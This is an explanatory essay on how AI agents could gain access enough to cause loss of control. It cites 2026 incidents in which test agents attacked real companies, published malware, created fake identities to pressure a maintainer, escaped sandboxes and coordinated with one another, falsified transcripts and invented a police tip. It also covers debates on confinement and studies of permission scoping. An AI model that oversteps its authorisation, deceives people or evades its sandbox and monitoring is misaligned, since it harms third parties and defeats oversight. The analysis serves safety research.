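Without a way to communicate, copies would find some plans very difficult. Anthropic works through a case in which a plan succeeds only if exactly one copy acts, since no action achieves nothing and several would raise the chance of discovery. Suppose *n* copies each have a good opportunity and each acts independently with probability *p*. The chance that exactly one acts is

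P(exactly one) = n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1).

The chance that exactly one copy acts is highest when p = 1/n, so that one copy acts on average. The chance is then (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is about 44 percent for three copies and about 37 percent for 10,000. Even if every copy used this probability, the plan would fail more often than it succeeded.

The calculation applies only to plans that need a single actor. If a plan works better when more copies join in, the copies don't need to agree on who goes first. They only need something to prompt them all at about the same time. Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster could do this by making power easier to take, and that one agent's visible attempt could lead others to join it. He thinks it very unlikely that agents would all act at exactly the same moment without coordinating. The danger grows as the period in which they would have to act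 gets longer, until people have enough time to deal with each attempt before the next.

Access to the ledgers alone would not be enough for a decisive strategic advantage under any of the four types. Even if all 10,000 copies moved money on the same day, banks could freeze the accounts, and the police and the armed forces would be unaffected. The copies' combined access would approach a decisive strategic advantage only if it included things like payment networks, large computing centres or weapons. How likely that is depends on how many important institutions come to use the same few models, and how much they let those models do.

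### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues describe society as being in a "state of vulnerability" when an advanced AI system has enough access and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off. The term applies whether humans gave the system that access or it got the access by itself. It also applies if the system doesn't have the access yet but could acquire it independently.

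In their account, a malfunction sets off the loss of control. It could be misalignment or an ordinary fault that nobody had anticipated. Loss of control is broader here than a decisive strategic advantage, and includes both human extinction and "bounded" events that people could contain at great cost.

Stix and colleagues describe two ways into this state, one led by humans and the other by AI. People might give an advanced system a critical role and broad permissions because they misjudge it or want to keep up with competitors. Or the system might get around its limits and obtain resources nobody meant it to have. The danger could be the same either way, which counts against the idea that AI is dangerous only when it is granted authority.

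The state is hard to detect because it also depends on access a system could acquire, which a list of current permissions would not show. In late 2025, Stix and colleagues noted that experts appeared to agree that AI was not yet capable enough for loss of control. Models have improved a great deal since then, and it is hard to say whether that is still true because it is unclear which capabilities matter.

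Stix and colleagues also argue that most paths out of a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that no malfunction will ever happen. A risk above zero is not enough to support that conclusion. If the chance were 1 percent every year, the cumulative chance over a century would be about 63 percent. If it started at 1 percent and better safeguards halved it each year, the cumulative chance would never exceed about 2 percent. Stix and colleagues accept that monitoring, control measures and emergency plans might prevent a loss of control indefinitely, but they expect this to be difficult because the risk can change whenever a system gets a new capability, permission or use.

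The 10,000 ledgers only partly fit this account. Humans made all the choices, so the route is human-led, but none of the firms put an advanced system into a critical role. A reviewer who examined any one deployment would find an assistant that helps a small business with its invoices. Stix and colleagues advise checking even deployments that are not high-stakes for failures that could cascade across interconnected systems. But to find the problem with the ledgers, a reviewer would also have to ask how many other firms use the same model, and the plumber in Leeds has no way of knowing that.

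## Recorded cases of agents going beyond what they were asked

The building firm and the 10,000 ledgers are invented, but several real agents went far beyond their tasks in 2026. Testers deliberately gave some of these agents internet access. Others had it because of a mistake, and one large group obtained it even though their developer had tried to keep them offline. If it matters whether humans supplied the access, the agents should have behaved differently from one case to another.

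Most of the cases come from cybersecurity tests. Developers run these tests to learn how much damage a model could do, so they switch off filters that would normally stop it and ask it to attack a practice network. In a common format called capture the flag, the model must break into a machine and retrieve secret text, the flag. Agents in these tests are authorised to attack systems in the exercise, and the problem arises when they reach systems outside it.

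### Access given on purpose

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on two practice networks, 122 times in total. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

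Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3 percent). These rates are rough because the actions were connected, and most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged its proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its answer to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair." A human maintainer refused the code.

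The agent also sent messages and files to real people and tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them. One agent left public notes offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases the attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

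AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools. It had not told them to leave strangers alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The agents therefore had permissions for almost anything the connection allowed, which was much more than AISI had authorised. AISI could not have authorised the rest anyway, because the maintainer had not agreed to any of it and GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service.

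The agents overstepped partly because of the test's design. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge could not be solved within the intended limits. But some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were affecting real people. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also reviewed the case later and judged the model's behaviour severe.

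### Access left open by mistake

Anthropic found four incidents in its capture-the-flag tests, all in environments built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack. The incidents involved seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each, and Anthropic describes what four models did.

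In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its session attacking its fictional target without success, then found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model downloaded the company's user records and deleted a user's account.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programs are installed, to get the fictional company to install it. Registering an account took a long time, and at one point the model tried and failed to get money for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within the hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that screen new packages. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.

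An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically. The model concluded that the real internet was a replica, broke into an outside system, and stopped after it recognised the name of a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command did not work, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine.

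A grant is a decision, and nobody decided to give these models internet access. Anthropic and its partner both believed they had withheld it. Humans can be said to have supplied the access only in the sense that a tenant who forgets to lock the door lets in a burglar. The reply in step 3 was supposed to identify a choice that people could have made differently, but the access here came from a configuration error.

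In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described the three cases known at the time as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about their surroundings. In September, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

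By then the company had also searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It had widened the search after finding the fourth incident in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* summarises a smaller review, which found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the test environment.

### Access denied

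*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests in July that ran in sandboxes meant to cut OpenAI's agents off from the internet and from one another. The agents could still reach an internal service for installing software packages. They found a way to leave each other notes there, which grew into a message board, and then exploited flaws in the service to reach the public internet.

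Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An internal research model drove the attack, and some GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

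Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI conducting an independent investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

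METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the flags by other means, but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted those flags days earlier and passed. OpenAI also reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had not been solved by any of its models before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack.

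The independent findings also have limits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was missing some of the activity, and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was outside the scope of their investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

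This case is the hardest for step 3. Humans had supplied the package service and a shared login for it, and in May agents had built an earlier message board using only that login, without exploiting any flaw. But OpenAI had deliberately withheld internet access, and the agents gained it anyway. The package service was also a grant, as a defender of the grant view can point out, but then the grant an agent needs to be dangerous can be as small as the ability to install software, which most coding agents need.

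### Routine tests and everyday work

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had a much more ordinary task than the agents in the cybersecurity tests. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that included a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, but the page contained no description.

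Philadelphia police flagged a fake murder tip from an Anthropic AI model as spam and did not pass it on for investigation. They criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), an article that quotes the company's report of October 9, includes the wording of the model's instructions. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. The model had permission to use the form, and arguably authorisation too, since filling in a form is an obvious example of a task on a web page. But nobody had authorised it to invent evidence in a murder case. Doing so took no hacking skill, and an ordinary assistant with a browser could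 do the same.

The October report also covers Claude models that exploited software flaws on outside servers or worked around restrictions to get data available only for a fee. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

Earlier signs appeared in everyday work. According to an Anthropic report quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Claude Opus 4.6 in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to complete its tasks. It was also aggressive in acquiring authentication tokens during internal pilot use.

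There are few estimates of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* draws on 8,600 real transcripts, some from the public SWE-chat collection and some from internal work. In 1.9 percent of the SWE-chat sessions, a coding agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. At that rate, a team with 500 sessions a week would have nine or ten such cases a week.

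Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos Preview is far lower, but the gap between the two estimates is smaller than it looks because Anthropic's rate is per completion. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's documentation, reports attempts to circumvent restrictions in under 0.01 percent of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long session can contain hundreds. If each of 100 responses had an independent 0.01 percent chance of including such an attempt, about 1 percent of sessions would contain at least one. The two estimates also cover different behaviours.

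### Whether agents treat what they can reach as what they may do

Opus 4.7 seems to have treated access as a sign of permission. In its written reasoning, it recognised that it had found a real company's website, but it took the site to be part of the exercise because the site shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network.

Anthropic investigated this by pausing the transcript at various points and asking the model questions. In 89 percent of its answers the model said the company was real, and in 75 percent it said it was authorised to access the system. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It rarely raised the matter unprompted. When the researchers replayed key moments, only 1.5 percent of the re-runs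 contained reasoning that questioned who owned the system or whether the model had authorisation.

The researchers also edited the transcript just before the attack and let the model continue from there, a method called resampling. The table shows how often the model then acted against the real company.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to get past a login | Total |
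|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| A note from the test's operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behaviour hardly changed when it saw more evidence that the company was real, but it changed a lot when it saw evidence that the attack was unauthorised. The model apparently treated access as permission unless told otherwise. This is encouraging for anyone who can write its instructions, but it helps outsiders less, because a company that doesn't know about the exercise has no reason to post a notice about it.

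Step 3 of the argument also moves from access to authority without specifying who granted it. Opus 4.7 abandoned its version of that inference as soon as somebody asked who had granted the authority. But in practice, an agent that makes the inference behaves as though every grant of access came with authorisation.

The early version of Opus 4.6 behaved similarly. Every time the researchers asked, it said it had authorisation. It never described its targets as most likely belonging to unrelated third parties.

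Before Mythos 5 published its package, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and unacceptable. It then decided that it was in a simulation and kept to that view. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted only 1 percent that way.

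The researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that possibility in about 88 percent of re-runs with the added evidence, up from 11 percent without it, but went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. It abandoned its original route only when the output included a line explicitly stating that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22 percent of re-runs.

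A reminder of the task's limits worked well for a short time. The researchers inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of re-runs when this message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. The researchers were interrupting an attack already under way, so a limit set at the start might work better. In a 20-hour task, though, the original instructions will usually be much more than three turns back.

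The internal research model behaved much better when it had an acceptable way to stop. In one set of re-runs, the researchers told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It gave up within four turns of its target disappearing every time. This suggests that the model had attacked outsiders largely because it was stuck, since a drive to get onto the internet would not have disappeared so easily.

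Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. OpenAI describes one that paused because it had no authorisation to harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation, although no agent on the board had the authority to give it. Other agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

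Evidence from outside these incidents is more limited, but it also suggests that agents go beyond what they were asked to do. The US standards agency NIST reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models using their search tools to look up answers to the test questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, where many such tests are stored, the models' performance fell by about 15 percent. *Door's locked, try the window* asked coding agents to fix bugs in files they could not edit, and found that their fixes were often correct but got around the restriction.

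Agents therefore treat authorisation in different ways. Opus 4.7 inferred it from access, Mythos 5 concluded that it didn't need it, and an agent at OpenAI accepted it from a peer. All three had a task that they could not complete by the intended route, or had failed to complete so far, and a strong tendency to keep trying.

### Attempts to reproduce the behaviour

Seven runs are too few to show how common such behaviour is, so Anthropic built simulated versions. In one scenario, a model could solve a capture-the-flag task only by going outside the task's stated limits. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting a malicious file or breaking into a third party's system. In another scenario, a model could not finish ordinary software and data engineering work without testing or breaking through the boundary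 of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in capture the flag | Attempt to escape the sandbox in coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the comparison, did much better than Mythos 5 in capture the flag, but no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, both of which had attacked real systems. The first column therefore doesn't show steady progress. The second column looks more like a trend, and it also shows that agents cross boundaries in ordinary technical work, when no one has told them to attack anything.

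The absolute rates are less reliable than the differences between models, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often real users create similar conditions. In every capture-the-flag run with a severely harmful action, the model had also correctly stated that some part of the situation was fake, so some of these models might have held back in a real network. The real incidents give little reason to expect that, however, since Mythos 5 wrongly said the real internet was fake.

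Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models in the table carried it out, but a variant of Opus 4.8 did in 38 percent of runs. Researchers had deliberately trained this variant in environments that encouraged reward hacking, getting a high score by unintended means. All nine models had the same access, so the difference came from how they tended to use it.

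### Test conditions and ordinary assistants

The bookkeeper's assistant has no instructions to attack anything, and it runs with safeguards that the cybersecurity tests left out. For these reasons, Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic also found that its filters for hacking requests would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. The automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's, possibly because that run looked so much like a normal exercise.

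OpenAI found a larger effect. Its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Both companies made these estimates after the fact and about their own products, but the estimates are plausible because ordinary products give a model instructions about how to behave that the tests omitted.

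The agents' aims also limit what we can learn about seizure from these cases. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and no attempts to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. That finding doesn't extend to the other cases. The agent in AISI's test edited its activity to look harmless, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated with each other. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small stretches that agents had successfully falsified.

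Even these agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and none of them tried to keep control of anything for its own sake. But some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group, which a seizure of control would also have to do after its first steps. They did this to get a good score, so an agent can start accumulating resources without wanting to rule.

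The record is also skewed. These cases are public because developers and a government institute kept complete transcripts and searched them. Ordinary users rarely keep such records or have anyone to read them, and victims may not notice what happened. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations in its July report and reached two, neither of which had detected that an AI had been in its systems. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, but the account of them so far is the company's own.

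## Whether the access can be withheld or narrowed

After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic took internet access away from some of its models, so at least one company has been able to refuse it. How far others could do the same matters a great deal to the grant view, because a grant gives little protection if nobody could realistically refuse it. One firm can easily disconnect its assistant from the bank, but a whole industry would find it much harder to stop selling assistants that connect to banks.

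### The case against confinement

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers won't confine their systems and that confinement would fail if they tried. They recall that fifteen years earlier, sceptics expected anyone who built an advanced AI to keep it in a "box", where it could affect the world only by talking to well-trained and suspicious gatekeepers. They replied that burying the computers in concrete would make an AI safe but useless, because people build such systems to cure diseases or invent technologies, and asking for an invention already gives the system a way to influence the world.

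Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a system that may talk only to a woman called Alice, who is supposed to turn its ideas into new technology. If no human could have invented the technology, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't understand, and she will in effect be acting for the system. The system doesn't have to trick her for this to happen, although they think a sufficiently smart one could. Yudkowsky once won $20 by playing the AI in a private chat and persuading the person who played the gatekeeper to let him out, but one game between two people is weak evidence about what a machine could do.

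The argument about Alice is strong for inventions that nobody can check, but much weaker for most of what assistants do now. When a bookkeeper's assistant reports a duplicate invoice, the bookkeeper can compare the two documents. There are also many options between a computer buried in concrete and a system with unlimited influence, and some of them sacrifice very little usefulness. For example, a program that lists overdue invoices works just as well in a container with no network connection. The builders of the most capable systems hope to sell work that people can't check, and confinement becomes less useful as people ask for more of that work.

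Kaj Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), gives a fuller account of how confinement could fail. He argues that an AI could come to act autonomously by several separate routes, so blocking one is not enough. The table compares his routes with what had happened by late 2026.

| Route | Sotala's reasoning | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | A capable system finds a weakness in its confinement or persuades someone to help | OpenAI's agents got out of a test sandbox, mainly to learn how their work was scored |
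| Release for profit or because of competition | Businesses that automate more outcompete those that automate less | Browsing, code execution and connections to other services became standard features |
| Release on moral grounds | People come to feel that the AI deserves to act freely | Not a factor in the incidents described above |
| Release because people trust the system | Researchers think it is too weak to do harm, or believe it shares human values | AISI gave agents open internet access without telling them to leave strangers alone |
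| Release out of desperation | A dying person or the losing side in a war accepts the risk | Not a factor in the incidents described above |
| Confined but in control anyway | People stop checking advice that has usually been right | Users approved nearly every action Claude Code proposed, but could still switch it off |

Sotala was right that competition would push companies to give AI more access, although they have not yet gone as far as he described. He imagined businesses putting an AI in charge, and expected startups to do this first because established companies would have so much to lose from a malfunction. He noted that the risk of large losses doesn't always deter companies. After Knight Capital lost $440 million through a software glitch in 2012, other trading firms continued to let algorithms trade. Large companies have been quick to offer AI access to personal data. Yudkowsky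 and Soares point to Microsoft and Apple, whose products include AI that can see a user's email, photos and calendar, though this is much less than the authority to run a company.

His last route is the hardest to block by withholding access, because the system needs only people who listen to it. Sotala cites an observation by Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky that officials often follow procedures to the letter so that nobody can blame them for a mistake. Following an AI's recommendation would protect them even better. Sotala also gives the example of a robot that points out hostile snipers to soldiers. If the soldiers have learned to trust it and fire where it points, giving the robot a gun would change little.

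Developers do set some limits on their systems, so the prediction that they won't confine them is too strong if it means they will set none. Claude's code runs in an isolated container, and by default Claude asks before it sends an email. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges such limits but says that people regularly break them. It cites 2024 research that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks for building products on language models, and 19 of those vulnerabilities let an attacker run code remotely. OpenAI's test sandbox failed in a similar way in July 2026.

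Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a company that kept its AI tightly constrained would lose out to a more reckless one. This makes it hard for any single company to withhold access, but all of them could still do so together, since a rule that applied to every company would remove most of the disadvantage.

### The case for ordinary controls

Narayanan and Kapoor think that companies can keep AI under control with methods that other industries already use. They agree with critics of confinement that having a person approve every action rarely works, because either the person starts approving everything without checking or customers choose a less safe product that doesn't ask. But they see many options between that and trusting the model completely. Auditors can test a system before and during its use, and monitoring can alert a person only when something unusual happens. Circuit breakers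 can stop a system that crosses a preset limit. Designers can make actions reversible and apply least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do the most to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was careful about deployment and did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had worse safety records and dropped out. They accept that social media went differently. It is hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, so the companies' reputations suffered less, and regulators were slow to act.

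Assistants resemble both cases. If the building firm's assistant sends money to the wrong account, the firm notices and may switch to another product. When Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the harm fell on people who were not Anthropic's customers. The market therefore gives developers a good reason to protect the firm's money but a weaker one to protect outsiders, and Narayanan and Kapoor would want regulation to address that weaker incentive.

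A larger problem for their position is that organisations have rarely achieved least privilege even with ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, of which 99.8 percent had more privileges than they needed. It also cites one vendor's analysis of cloud services, in which the people and programs with accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. These figures show that people seldom narrow access when broad access is easier, though not that narrowing is impossible.

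A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues against government restrictions on what AI companies can release. It favors making society more resilient instead, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

Stix and colleagues focus on access because a company can decide whether an assistant needs an affordance, such as a browser, without first settling which capabilities could lead to a loss of control. They advise the company to ask first whether the task requires the affordance. If it does, the company should consider every action the affordance makes possible, block the harmful ones through permissions, and repeat the review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

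Following this advice, the building firm could remove the browser that is logged in to the bookkeeper's accounts. The bookkeeper uses the assistant to look up suppliers, and a search of stored results would usually be enough for that, so the assistant would lose little of its usefulness.

Narrowing access sometimes means giving up benefits. Stix and colleagues treat permissions as a trade-off in which a company weighs what it gains from broader ones against the risk of less human oversight. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. Their advice assumes that people can choose narrow access, but they expect growing economic and strategic pressure to lead people increasingly to give AI systems broader access and more important work.

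### Access that Anthropic took back

Access can be withdrawn, as Anthropic's response to the July incidents shows. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused some of the riskier environments in which it trains models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards them for success. By the time of the report, both kinds of test and most of the paused training had resumed.

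The tests resumed under new rules. Outside partners now have to run them without internet access by default, in a sandbox that connects only to the model, and check this setup before every test. They also have to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which had proved false in the July incidents. Anthropic still allows exceptions for tests that need the internet. In October it also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

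Another withdrawal of access began in April, before the incidents. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it, and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a time. A company under heavy competitive pressure therefore put off product work to narrow access, which counts against the claim that developers won't.

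All of this concerned Anthropic's own systems and its testing partners. The new rules for tests don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. During the same months, Anthropic made it easier for customers' agents to act without asking, by replacing approval prompts with an automatic check. The difference was reasonable, since attack tests without safeguards are riskier than ordinary use. But switching off internet access in a test makes the test somewhat less realistic, while switching it off in a product would drive customers away. Anthropic's example is good evidence that a developer can withdraw access within its own operations, but much weaker evidence that the industry could withdraw it from ordinary assistants.

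### Permissions that fit the task

A company that won't remove access altogether can still narrow it. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much exposure this removes and how much work it blocks. Before each task starts, his system uses three layers to decide which permissions the agent gets. The first limits the agent to what its department may use. In the second, a small language model predicts from the task description which permissions the task needs. The third forbids certain dangerous combinations of permissions.

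Noyan used 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed from a set of fifteen. He trained the model on 500 tasks and tested the system on the other 100. He measured exposure by giving three points to each of the riskiest permissions, two points to each in the middle group and one point to each of the safest. An agent with all fifteen permissions had 31 points of exposure.

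| What the agent received | Average exposure per task | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen permissions | 31 points | None |
| Everything its department may use | 22.35 points | 27.9% |
| What both the department limit and the task model allowed | 4.85 points | 84.4% |

The reduction counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted no permissions would score 100 percent. Noyan therefore also counted how often the system withheld a necessary permission, which happened in 23 percent of the tasks. Before the experiments, he had set two conditions for practical use: fewer than 10 percent of tasks could lose a needed permission, and the system's grants had to be at least 90 percent precise. None of the settings he tried met both conditions.

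Of the remaining 4.85 points, only about half a point came from permissions that the task didn't need. The rest came from access the agent needed to do its work, which better prediction could not remove. Narrowing can remove most of the excess, but someone who wants the work done has to accept the access it requires.

The model that assigned permissions was tiny by current standards and took about fourteen minutes to train, yet it did the job roughly as well as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model. This is encouraging for people who worry about controlling systems smarter than their overseers, because the job requires understanding only the task, not everything the agent might do. However, the model relies on the task's description, and Noyan acknowledges that it would grant too much access if an attacker altered that description. The test tasks also came from the same invented company as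 the training tasks, so the system might do worse in a real company.

### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Noyan's system withholds permissions before the agent starts. A company could instead leave several tools connected and rely on the agent to pick the least powerful one that works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents do this. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with one task and six simulated tools. All six could complete the task, but three had more privileges than necessary. In one scenario, an agent had to change the name of an employee's manager. It could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database, bypassing the usual checks.

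The less powerful tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection. Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a more powerful tool within five turns while it still had a less powerful one to try. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent.

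Errors made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Agents in the July incidents also went furthest when the intended route had failed, though they were attacking systems, not updating personnel records.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce unnecessary privilege. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. Both learned to refuse far more harmful requests, but the rate of unnecessary privilege fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent in one and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent in the other. Training aimed directly at unnecessary privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to about 27 percent.

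A follow-up study, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the original measure misses much of the problem. It ran the same scenarios on eight models, with each weaker tool failing on the first call and working on the second, so no agent ever needed a powerful one. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18 percent of scenarios by the original definition, but it used one at some point in 87 percent, usually after trying each weaker tool once.

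Parkinson and colleagues then labeled each tool with its level of privilege. For one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, this halved the rate of early use from 38.4 to 19.1 percent. Most of the improvement was only a delay, because the model still used a powerful tool after trying all three weaker ones. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry before escalating. With both, the share of tasks the model completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 percent.

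Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never took unnecessary privileges, but without labels or the extra instruction it completed only about 20 percent of the tasks. It usually tried each of the weaker tools once, then stopped and reported the failure. That might please a security officer but would annoy an employee who needed the record changed.

Both studies used only simulated tools, and the models they tested are older than the best ones of late 2026. The results also vary with the setup. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 55.9 percent in the first study and 12.9 percent in the second. Even so, the studies give a good reason not to rely on an agent's restraint. If the building firm doesn't want its assistant to edit the list of payees, it should disconnect that function, because an assistant told to use it only when necessary may stop following that instruction after the first error message.

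### What narrowing leaves open

Narrowing permissions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations, like the bookkeeper's mailbox together with a networked container. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project, which requires two read-only tools for that project. A common type of access token would give it about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project the user can open. In a reported attack on this kind of setup, instructions hidden in a public project led an agent to read the user's private projects and publish what it found. A narrower token would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix a bug, which requires permission to change code.

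The attack combined text from strangers, private data and a way to send information out. Noyan tested rules against such combinations. One rule stopped an agent from both reading a database and making web requests unless its department needed to do both. The rules added nothing while the task model was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without the task model, they reduced exposure by 11.5 to 13.6 percent in three departments, but blocked 6 to 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission of the pair. Checking which permissions an agent uses during a task should avoid most of these failures, but Noyan did not test that.

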